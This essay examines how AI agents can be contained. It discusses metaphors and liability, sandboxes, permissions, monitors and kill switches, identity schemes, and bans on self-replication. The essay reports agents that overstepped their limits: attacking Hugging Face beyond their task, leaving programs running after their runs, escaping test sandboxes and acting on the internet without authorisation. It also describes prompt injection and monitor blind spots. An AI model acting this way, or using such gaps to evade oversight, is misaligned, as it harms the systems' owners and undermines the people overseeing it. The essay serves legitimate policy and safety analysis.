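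*The 'War Games' Problem*, by a technology law scholar in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that software can be expected to try every available way of reaching its goal if its makers do not specify what it may do, and that computer scientists have known this for decades. Headlines about rogue agents suggest that companies could have done little to prevent this behavior. Calling agents a new species might have the same effect, since a species does not sound like something a company made.

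Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, compares AI agents to hammers. In Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026), he says the person who wields the hammer should face the consequences. He also says audit trails show that, in many of the "rogue" AI cases, people had instructed the agents to act as they did.

People once blamed computers in much the same way, according to Crooked Timber's *If a chatbot prompt like 'find Australian medicine statistics'* (2026). In the 1960s "the computer made a mistake" was a routine excuse, until people learned to look for bad data or a badly written program. When recent network failures kept many Australians from reaching emergency services, people blamed the phone companies, not the companies' computers. If an agent causes damage and no one can tell whether its user or its developer was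 at fault, the article proposes making each liable for the full amount and letting them divide the cost.

Companies have money at stake in how people describe these incidents. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's contract terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would instead expose both the builders and operators of agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking.

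The critics are right that an agent's independence should not excuse its developer. But Ferguson's hammer analogy does not fit the Hugging Face attack well, because a person who swings a hammer chooses what it hits. The agents chose Hugging Face as a target themselves, in a test that OpenAI's staff had chosen, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task.

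Comparing AI agents to a species doesn't have to hide anyone's responsibility for them. Australia has wild rabbits largely because a settler named Thomas Austin released about two dozen of them on his estate in 1859. Suleyman uses the phrase "silicon species" to accuse companies of creating one.

### Evidence that metaphors change opinions

*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) claims that the usual terms for AI distort people's understanding and misdirect public concern. Researchers can test such claims. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites decades of psychological research in which metaphors for subjects such as crime and illness changed how people behaved.

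In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky ran the best-known experiment on how metaphors affect people's opinions. They gave people a report that described crime in a city as either a beast or a virus. Readers of the beast version were more likely than readers of the virus version to recommend policing and punishment, and less likely to recommend social reform. Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results.

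*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 815 people in the United States, most of whom read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these texts used human terms such as "think", and the other half described the same facts in terms of mechanisms. Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether the user, the developer or the AI system was most responsible for a harm.

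The combined results favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures, including responsibility and loss of human control, and were inconclusive on the other.

A separate group of 97 people read articles that explicitly warned about the dangers of AI. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. So reading could change people's minds, but the content seems to have mattered more than the style. Even the warnings didn't appear to change how much responsibility people assigned to users and developers.

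This is evidence against the claim that human-sounding language quickly shifts blame from companies to machines. The evidence is limited because each person read the texts in a single session, whereas people may see words like "rogue" in headlines for months.

Hou and colleagues didn't test species metaphors, and no published experiment seems to have measured how these metaphors affect people's views on AI risk or policy. They might have a larger effect than words like "think", because they also imply claims about reproduction and competition. An experiment could give readers an account of the same incident, varying only whether it describes the agents as an invasive species, as malware or as a company's product, then ask which policies they would support.

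### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the species comparison. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that utopian and dystopian visions of AI both mistakenly treat it as "akin to a separate species". They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies.

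In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan describes AI as a "normal" technology that may still change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades. He says businesses and governments have time to adapt because many obstacles separate a capable system from a useful one.

The slow adoption of new technology is a good argument against the risk of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker one against the risk from agents that copy themselves. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system because it has to test it, train its staff and satisfy regulators. An agent on hijacked servers would skip all of these steps.

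Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position after the incidents of 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September, they say companies should be liable for what their agents do. They agree with security specialists that known measures would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they do not think existing methods will be enough as agents improve. They want companies to invest more in control, meaning safeguards outside the model, much like technical containment. This would involve research into better methods, tools that make known methods easier to use, and changes within companies to ensure staff use them.

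They admit they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how uneven AI progress would be, so they did not expect hacking skills to improve so fast.

They think their prediction that warning signs would appear before serious harm has also held up. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still bad at hiding it and far from causing a disaster. This is fairly reassuring, but people can count only the incidents they know about. According to Techdirt, OpenAI apparently knew about its agents' messages on a German-language wiki many months before the public did, and a warning is of little use to others if it stays inside one company.

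The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, disputes both that advanced AI would spread slowly and that control would be enough without alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan still think additional money is better spent on control, but they now describe control as an unsolved problem.

The responsibility objection is limited because naming a liable company settles who pays, but its engineers still need a way to stop the next agent. Crooked Timber's article argues that no one can inspect hundreds of billions of parameters to find out why an agent did something, and that an agent built to get around obstacles will treat external limits as obstacles too. The remedy it usually proposes, taking away abilities such as logging in with passwords and making payments, amounts to containment.

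Kapoor and Narayanan consider the Morris worm a good analogy for what may soon happen in cybersecurity. It also illustrates the difference between accountability and control. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet much faster than he had intended. A friend tried to send instructions for stopping it, but the networks were too congested for many people to receive them in time. A court convicted Morris in 1990, long after administrators had cleaned up the affected machines.

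Liability can still improve control beforehand, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to restrict its agents or delay releasing them. Liability does much less once copies are running on machines the company cannot reach.

### Rival analogies

People compare agents to other things besides a new species, and each comparison leads to different expectations and policies.

| Analogy | What it predicts | Policy it suggests | Where it fails |
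|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive species | Agents spread where nothing holds them back and do damage without intending to | Check agents before release, watch for early arrivals and remove them quickly | Agents need hardware that people maintain, and developers can alter them |
| Domesticated animals | Agents stay useful while people decide which ones to copy, though some may escape | Choose carefully which agents to copy, license owners and make them pay for damage | Animals cannot read their owners' plans or write software |
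| Malware | Programs spread through security flaws, and attackers and defenders adapt to each other | Repair flaws, detect intruders and prosecute authors | Most malware follows fixed instructions and has no lawful use, but agents can change plans and do honest work |
| Corporations | Agents gather money and influence, mostly within the law, and try to change the law | Use registration, taxes, liability and competition law | Corporations act through people whom courts can punish, and cannot copy themselves in an hour |
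| Human immigrants | Newcomers do useful work, compete for some jobs and change the local culture | Set rules for entry, identification and eventual rights | Immigrants are people, with human needs and rights, and cannot multiply by copying |

The best analogy depends on who runs the agent. An agent on a company's own servers is most like a domesticated animal, while one that spreads through hijacked servers is more like malware. An agent that earns money and rents its own computing power is somewhat like a corporation, which is why Joseph compares legal personhood for agents to the corporate kind. Hendrycks told Fox News that AIs could become an invasive species "in the long run" (*AI could go 'Terminator,' gain upper hand over humans*).

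The comparison with immigrants draws attention to cultural influence, which the other comparisons mostly leave out. But it is the easiest to misuse, because it can make people think of immigrants as a technological threat.

Agents can move from one row of the table to another. In *Is AI becoming feral?*, Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez therefore prefer the word "feral", which describes such a change. For example, people brought goats to islands as livestock, and some escaped and stripped the vegetation. Ravetz and colleagues warn that trying to control a feral system can make it more dangerous, though people who recognise the problem early may still be able to stop it.

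The main historical example is the printing press, which helped spread the Reformation in ways its early users neither foresaw nor controlled. Calling the press feral stretches the word too far for an argument about competing agents, because people still had to build and operate every press. The change that matters here is the ability to reproduce without an owner's help, as a feral goat does.

Another reason Joseph is cautious about domestication is that he doesn't want people to apply all their moral intuitions about animals to agents. His warning about swarms of low-risk agents is also a reason not to copy the rules for pets. A dog-bite law relies on finding the dog that bit someone, but if agents cause harm only in combination, there may be no single agent to blame.

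Suppose a public website can handle 10,000 requests a minute, and each agent makes ten. The site works normally with 500 agents, but 2,000 agents make 20,000 requests a minute and overwhelm it. A tester examining any one agent would find nothing wrong, and removing that agent would cut the load by only ten requests a minute. Malware is the most useful of the five analogies here. Security teams already deal with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that can overwhelm a website with ordinary-looking requests. They measure total traffic as well as checking individual machines.

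## Technical containment

Most methods for containing AI agents come from computer security, where people were already using them to confine untrusted programs. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem: how to let someone else's program work on private data without letting it pass the data on. An AI agent is harder to confine because it may look for a way out to finish its task.

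### Boxes and oracles

Writers on AI turned confinement into the idea of an AI box, in which a very intelligent system would run on an isolated computer and communicate with its keepers only by text. Critics replied that the system might persuade its keepers to release it. In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this by playing the AI in typed conversations with two people who were sure they would never release one, and both let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums of money and won one. He never published the transcripts. A role-play with one gatekeeper is also weak evidence about a laboratory where several people would have to agree to release the system.

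An oracle is a boxed system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in 2012. For example, an oracle could tell a traveller which flight to take and leave the traveller to book it. This is safer than letting the system book the flight, but only if the traveller would notice a bad answer.

*On Controllability of AI* (Roman Yampolskiy, 2020) cites the philosopher David Chalmers's view that a system from which no information leaks would be "impossible, or at least pointless". It would be pointless because its owners could get no answers from it. Yampolskiy concludes that boxing, or isolating an AI from the outside world, is unlikely to work against powerful AI.

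*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats containment as an engineering problem. It proposes ways to build reliable isolation software for intelligent programs at every level of capability, including those much less capable than people. The paper uses "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably.

The first popular chatbots were close to oracles. Companies then connected them to browsers, email and payment accounts, because customers wanted them to do work as well as answer questions.

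### What the halting problem rules out

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which a journal published in 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue mathematically that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. They argue that this would be true even if people could write, in a precise programming language, a perfectly reliable set of rules that kept it from harming anyone.

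Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this in every case. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would run forever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever", so the procedure would be wrong either way.

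Now suppose a procedure called Harm(R, D) could decide whether any program R, given the input D, will harm people. Take any program T that is harmless in itself, with an input I, and build a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Harm someone.

The new program reaches the second step only if T stops. A procedure that could decide whether the new program is harmful could therefore also decide whether T stops. No procedure can do that for every T, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it is harmful.

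For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and delete a hospital's records if it finds one. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in effect, that there is no such number. To prove that the program is harmless, a checker would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

The hospital can still protect its records without a proof by keeping them on a computer that the program cannot reach. The program then cannot delete them, whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true. A time limit also avoids the problem. No general procedure can tell whether a program ever stops, but running it for a million steps shows whether it stops within a million steps.

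Yampolskiy points out that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. A checker may still be right about many specific programs, and it can reject every program it is unsure of, although this means rejecting some harmless ones. The result is a bigger problem for a plan that gives an agent wide access and relies on a monitor to recognise every harmful action in advance, because no monitor can do that for every possible program.

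Denying access also works only if the barrier functions as its builders believe and people are willing to do without whatever is on the other side. The proof does not address either condition.

### The layers around a travel agent

Suppose someone asks an agent to book flights to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel there, for no more than $1,500 in total.

The agent's programs can run in an isolated environment, or sandbox. One kind is a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one that the company built for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Code in the virtual machine can use only the folders the user has chosen, and passwords stay outside. The traveller could share a folder containing a copy of their passport but not their tax returns. This layer depends on the isolation software having no serious flaw.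 Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up well, while components it had written itself failed. A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it, so the agent could still damage the files in the shared folder.

A network limit lets the agent reach only certain websites, such as two airlines and a hotel-booking service. This is sufficient only if everything the agent can do on those sites is acceptable. Anthropic's documentation warns that permission to connect covers the whole destination, not just the operation a company has in mind, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). The traveller's agent needs the airline's site to buy a ticket, but the same site may let it cancel the traveller's other flights. The agent also reads whatever the permitted sites contain, so a hotel's page could include hidden text that instructs AI agents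 to book the most expensive suite, an attack called prompt injection.

Permissions can be narrower than access to a site. The traveller could give the agent a token, a digital pass that lets it read one week of their calendar but not their email, and that expires at midnight. Cowork uses a separate token for each session, so revoking one doesn't lock out the user. This layer relies on people knowing in advance what the agent will need. If the hotel emails a confirmation code, the agent can't read it, so the traveller has to step in or widen the permission.

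The traveller could use a payment card that the bank limits to $1,500 in total. A limit on each payment would be weaker, because 20 payments of $500 would come to $10,000. A two-hour time limit would stop the agent from comparing hotels forever, the way Bostrom's imaginary agent keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. Several US banks now limit how long their own agents can keep working, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026).

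Limits on each agent's spending and running time can fail when agents act together or leave something behind. If 1,000 agents each have a card with a $1,500 limit, they can spend $1.5 million between them. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident left programs that kept working after the agents' own runs had ended.

The model's weights also need protection. They can stay on the developer's servers while the travel agent's sandbox exchanges only text with the model, so an agent that took over the whole sandbox would still have no copy of them. The developer also has to guard the servers against thieves, dishonest employees and its own agents. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes giving people and programs only the access they need, for a limited time. These measures don't help when the traveller runs a downloadable model at home.

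An activity log records what the agent searched for, what it bought and who approved it. The log is reliable only if the agent can't edit it, so banks are moving such records out of their agents' reach. Even an accurate log may not reveal a problem. If hidden text on a web page leads the agent to book the wrong hotel, the log shows an ordinary, authorised purchase. Isolating an agent can also make it harder to observe. Some of Anthropic's business customers found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Their administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but those don't let them watch the agent live.

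The final layer is shutdown, which works differently at each level.

| Level | What someone does | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Ends the agent's program or cuts it off from the model | The agent's next step | Bookings it has already made and programs it has started elsewhere |
| Account | Cancels its card, tokens and cloud account | Payments and logins that use them | Anything it does through other accounts |
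| Hardware | Disconnects the machine or cuts its power | Everything on that machine, including other people's work | Copies on other machines |

Cancelling the card is probably enough to contain the travel agent. Cutting the power would be excessive, because the same processors may be running the model for thousands of other customers. Hardware shutdown also requires tracing an agent to a machine that people can reach, which is difficult, as Joseph pointed out.

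### Usefulness and isolation

An agent that could not reach the internet, log in or pay would be easy to contain, but it also could not do tasks such as booking a trip. Each tool that makes an agent more useful also gives it another way to affect the world. Two tools together can also allow something that neither allows alone. For example, an agent that can read email and fill in web forms can send a private email to a stranger. The number of pairs to check grows faster than the number of tools, from three pairs with three tools to 45 with ten.

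Banks have used the simplest form of containment, which is to deny agents access to the tool. Business Standard reports that US banks were already blocking outside companies' agents from customer accounts and transactions before the incidents of 2026. Under such a rule, an AI agent booking travel could find the flight, but the traveller would have to make the payment, so the agent would be closer to an oracle, which only answers questions.

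Another approach is to require the agent to ask a person before it acts. Anthropic tried this with Claude Code, an agent for programmers that works on the user's own computer. Users approved about 93% of its requests, and they reviewed each one less carefully as they saw more of them. The company then added a sandbox in which the agent could work without asking, and requests fell by 84%. So isolation does not always make an agent less useful, because users can leave a sandboxed agent alone for longer.

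Anthropic also lets a second AI model approve the safer requests. This model catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless ones. If ten of an agent's 1,000 actions go too far, the model stops about eight, misses two and blocks about four harmless ones. Anthropic therefore uses it inside a sandbox rather than as a replacement for one.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, Claude followed harmful instructions in 24 of 25 attempts because they seemed to come from its user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented the damage.

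The balance has still moved towards usefulness. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier. It argues that the better agents get at their work, the more is lost by not using them. This resembles the process Hendrycks described, in which companies hand over more authority as they get used to their agents. Even so, Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage for a general release.

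Telling an agent where its limits are can make it less likely to cross them, without taking away any of its tools. In November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, a test that gives its models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and puts something useful just outside. A second sandbox surrounds the first, so a model that leaves the first still can't reach the real world. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked or reached outside, or tried to, 21% to 32% of the time. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

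The newest models also misused what they found less often. Claude Mythos 5 misused it in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Exame notes that the models ran without the safeguards of released products and that the figures don't estimate how often this happens in everyday use. The figures suggest that clear rules and better training help a great deal. But at a rate of 1%, an agent given a million such tasks would still break the rules 10,000 times, and a barrier would have to stop it each time.

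### Pauses and repairs after the summer of 2026

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that agents had compromised its research systems, and it shut down the service that ran isolated programs for training. It also stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. That same day, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had separately suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

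A larger pause followed in August, when OpenAI found that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI, reports that OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tried smaller ones.

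OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code. It has also separated risky work from the internet so that no single failure should open a route out. It has removed shared services that might have had flaws, because one such flaw could weaken several barriers at once. Three barriers that each stop 90% of attempts let through one attempt in 1,000 if they fail independently, but it may be one in ten if all three depend on the same faulty service.

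Before the incidents, OpenAI had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. It now does so for its stronger models, and it estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The whole process could take an hour, and the agents that Air and colleagues tested could copy themselves to a poorly defended server in that time, so even a response this fast might come too late.

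In mid-August, Anthropic held that its most capable models did not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced narrower measures. After its own models broke into real organisations' systems, the company had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

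Anthropic blames those break-ins partly on poor operational security and partly on the models, which made excuses for harmful actions and were willing to take them to complete a narrow task. It also mentions an incident at AISI in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so isolating it well enough to prevent the harm would have made the test impossible.

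On 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced its new measures, one of its research models gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The monitoring system detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run should have stopped automatically and did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it and ended it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

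OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company built an offline training environment and used its strongest models to attack the boundaries. The models found previously unknown flaws and got out, and OpenAI repaired the flaws before resuming training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This conclusion does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice.

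Outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research also reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had uncovered several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

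To fix the problem with shutdown, OpenAI built a central system that can stop any model running in its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model stops producing output at most 35 seconds after the decision to stop its job. Each job has a number, and the software that runs the model checks that the number still has permission before producing any output, so shutdown doesn't depend on the job's cooperation. If Control Room fails, the models also stop, so a fault interrupts research instead of leaving agents unsupervised.

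The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring system decides to act. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the rest of a job's software may keep running without the model, and that OpenAI has released no independent test results. Control Room would have shortened the September incident considerably once someone had decided to stop the run, but it would not have resolved the staff's uncertainty about whether to stop it. It also could not stop a copy of a model on someone else's computers, where nothing would check for permission.

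OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, relies on sandboxes during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring when OpenAI's own staff use a model, and on protections against misuse and misalignment once customers have it. Isolation is therefore strictest before release. The 2026 incidents happened in research and testing, but many more copies of a model run after release, with far more tools.

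Most of these pauses followed an incident, but Anthropic said the one it announced on 30 November did not, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it to help develop more capable ones. On the same day, OpenAI, which says its September pause hurt it competitively, asked for common industry standards so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems do not fall behind those that hurry.

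## Institutional containment

A company can stop agents that run on its own servers, but it would need help from laws, courts and public bodies to stop an agent running on someone else's. The conditions for shutdown that Joseph set out in Harvard Magazine are a good test of whether these institutions can provide that help. Someone has to trace the harmful act to an agent, find the hardware and the person responsible, and force the hardware to stop.

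| Where the agent runs | Tracing the act | Finding the hardware and the person | Forcing a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud account | The provider's records usually lead to an account | The provider knows the machine, but the customer may have given a false name | The provider can close the account in minutes |
| A foreign data centre | The trail may end at an address abroad | The owner may refuse to name the customer | The foreign government has to agree |
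| Hijacked machines | Traffic appears to come from innocent owners | Investigators have to find each machine, and its owner is not responsible | Many owners have to act, or someone has to clean the machines remotely |
| A privately run open-weight model | The owner can hide behind an anonymising network | There may be no account or company to ask | Police need a location and a warrant |

Containment can go wrong even in the easiest case, as it did when agents running on the servers of a well-known American company attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without help, but OpenAI realised only days later that its tests were responsible, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, so the first condition took days to meet. Hugging Face could protect itself without meeting any of the conditions, because a victim can lock out an intruder without knowing who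 it is. However, the intruder can then try somewhere else.

### Identifiers for agents

Websites have few reliable ways to tell one agent from another. Several users can share an internet address, and a login token usually identifies the user rather than the agent, and only to one service. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt, Krueger and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system (roughly one chat session).

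An AI agent could have an identifier like the number on an aircraft's tail, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance records. The agent's identifier could lead to its safety information, past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents it started. If an agent divided a harmful task among 50 helpers, an investigator who caught one helper could find the rest.

Identifying only the model would not tell individual agents apart. Agents from the same release share a model hash, a short code computed from the weights, so *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes the hash as a partial identifier. The hash also changes if even one weight changes, so a modified copy would no longer match the original.

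A website also needs a way to check that an identifier is genuine. An attacker might alter one on its way to the website, forge one, or attach a real one to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can deal with the first two attacks, and existing standards for binding a label to content could help with the third. These measures don't stop an agent from using its valid identifier to buy something for an agent that has none, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager.

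Developers would issue the identifiers, and banks and other services would ask for them before letting an agent make a large payment or contact people. Under Chan and colleagues' proposal, agents without identifiers could still use these services, but more slowly. The delay would put pressure on a company whose customers are waiting, but much less on an agent that can wait for months.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by some of the same researchers, proposes linking agents to a legally responsible person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep that party's name confidential and release it for good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Certificates could state which tools an agent can use or how much supervision it has.

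Certificates can also mislead. The company TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites but often did none of the checks it claimed to do. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Dishonest operators may be especially keen to get a certificate for their agents.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards on 17 February 2026 and asked for comments on agent identity, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury says that this may lead to a demonstration project, and that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence regulators and buyers. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. An update to the *International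 AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes would work on a large scale.

### Labelled traffic and expiry dates

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who teaches with Joseph, made two simpler proposals in the Atlantic in 2024. Agents would label the data they send over the internet as coming from an agent, and they would stop after a certain amount of time, number of actions, or amount of impact.

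Labels would let a website treat agents differently from people. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues describes a similar idea, separate channels for agents. If a harmful program began spreading from agent to agent, a payment service could close the agent channel and keep serving its human customers. The service could encourage agents to use that channel by making it faster than the human one. But an agent trying to avoid attention could still pose as a person, and agents can write ordinary software that carries no label.

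An expiry date works without any of Joseph's three conditions, because the agent stops even if no one is looking for it. This would suit agents that people start and then forget. An agent that books a trip to Lisbon could expire on the day of the return flight. The rule would also have to cover anything the agent starts, because its programs could otherwise outlast it, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. Whoever controls the agent's software can still remove the date.

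### Ball's identity scheme

In Hyperdimensional, Ball proposes identifiers for both agents and human users. Each agent would have a unique number for as long as it existed, like an American's Social Security number. If someone sent an agent to order a product, the shop would see that the buyer was an agent and whose agent it was.

Ball wants to preserve anonymous speech. A social media account could show that a real person had opened it without revealing who. But no one could rent large amounts of cloud computing or order synthetic DNA anonymously.

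Self-sovereign agents would have identifiers not linked to any human user. Agents that committed crimes would be blacklisted from the legitimate economy, and their assets would be frozen. Law-abiding agents could keep trading, with some restrictions. Buying property and operating heavy machinery might require a responsible human, because Ball does not want self-sovereign agents to buy all the houses on his block and bulldoze them.

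Ball leaves open whether the number should belong to a single running agent or to a whole model family. If it belonged to a family, enough crimes by some copies could put every self-sovereign copy on the blacklist. He expects agents to do most AI research within a few years, and thinks this threat would encourage them to align their successors well. But collective punishment would also hit copies that had done nothing wrong, and a company could use a rival's model to commit crimes to get it blacklisted. Individual numbers avoid both problems, but an agent that expected to be caught could start a copy and register it as a new agent.

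Ball opposes a total ban on self-sovereign agents because it would deny them legitimate work and push them towards crime. He compares such a ban to the War on Drugs, which he thinks worsened many of the drug trade's harms.

Suppose an agent saves $1 an hour from lawful work and expects to continue for another 2,000 hours. It could commit a fraud that brings in $500 but carries a 50% chance of putting it on the blacklist. On average, the fraud would cost it $1,000 in lost savings, so lawful work pays better. Under a total ban, the agent has no lawful savings to lose, and the fraud is worth the full $500.

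In the same example, Ball's scheme could fail if a blacklisted agent can get a new identity for $50, because the fraud would then cost it only $25 on average. The threat of blacklisting also does little to deter agents that do not care about staying in operation, and some of the Hugging Face agents risked their own runs to help others. A total ban has an advantage here, because a cloud provider could close any account with no human behind it without first proving a crime.

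The scheme is far from working. Ball doubts the US government is competent or trusted enough to lead it, and suggests that a startup or non-profit that does not yet exist might lead it instead, with the government as a partner. One reader of his essay objected that identifying who is accountable for a decision doesn't show whether the decision was right.

### Bans on self-replication

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete", as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research puts it. They expect partial control to favour the systems that escape it. By this reasoning, Ball's scheme could make things worse if the authorities caught agents with genuine identifiers and missed those with forged ones, because the agents with forged ones would then leave more copies.

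Müller and colleagues justify early action with the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle helps them less than it appears to, because it covers only cost-effective measures. Complete control would mean supervising every computer that can run a capable model, including those in people's homes. A ban on unsupervised copying by commercial agents would be much cheaper, but it would be the imperfect control they warn about.

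Ball objects to banning agents that have no owner, but a government could restrict their copying without banning them. It could let such an agent work but require permission for each new copy. The agent would then have lawful income to lose, and people would decide how many copies there were. Rana and Singh propose banning agents from acquiring cloud computing, which would go further and rule out self-sovereign agents altogether.

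A ban would also fill a gap in the law. Hacking laws already cover an agent that copies itself onto a hijacked machine, but an agent that rents a server and starts a copy there may not break any law. Under a ban, cloud providers would have to stop unauthorised copies as soon as they learned of them, and prosecutors could charge whoever released the agent. This might deter some of the people who have told Ball they plan to release swarms of agents, but convicting them would not remove agents that had already spread.

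### Checks on cloud customers

Banks have to find out who their customers are, and governments could require the same of cloud providers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. It had not finalized the rule when a new administration took office a year later.

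In such a system, opening an account or placing an unusually large order would trigger the check. Joseph's second condition would then be easy to meet for an agent in a cloud account, because the provider would know both the machine and the person. All the models in AISI's 2025 tests failed a simulated identity check, though AISI expected that to change. An agent could also pay someone to open an account, or steal one.

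The size at which checks begin matters too. Ball would end anonymity only for large-scale computing, but a small model can run on one processor that rents for $1 or $2 an hour, so an agent renting one might look like a student with a hobby. If checks began at 100 processors, 1,000 agents with one processor each would avoid them. Banks have a similar problem with customers who split a large deposit into small ones, so they look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Cloud providers could do the same, but agents could spread across several providers, which would then have to share customer information.

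### Duties to report incidents

The victim of an attack often can't tell which agent carried it out, but the developer may be able to. Reports from developers therefore help with Joseph's first condition.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. They must tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and an accompanying voluntary code allows up to five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

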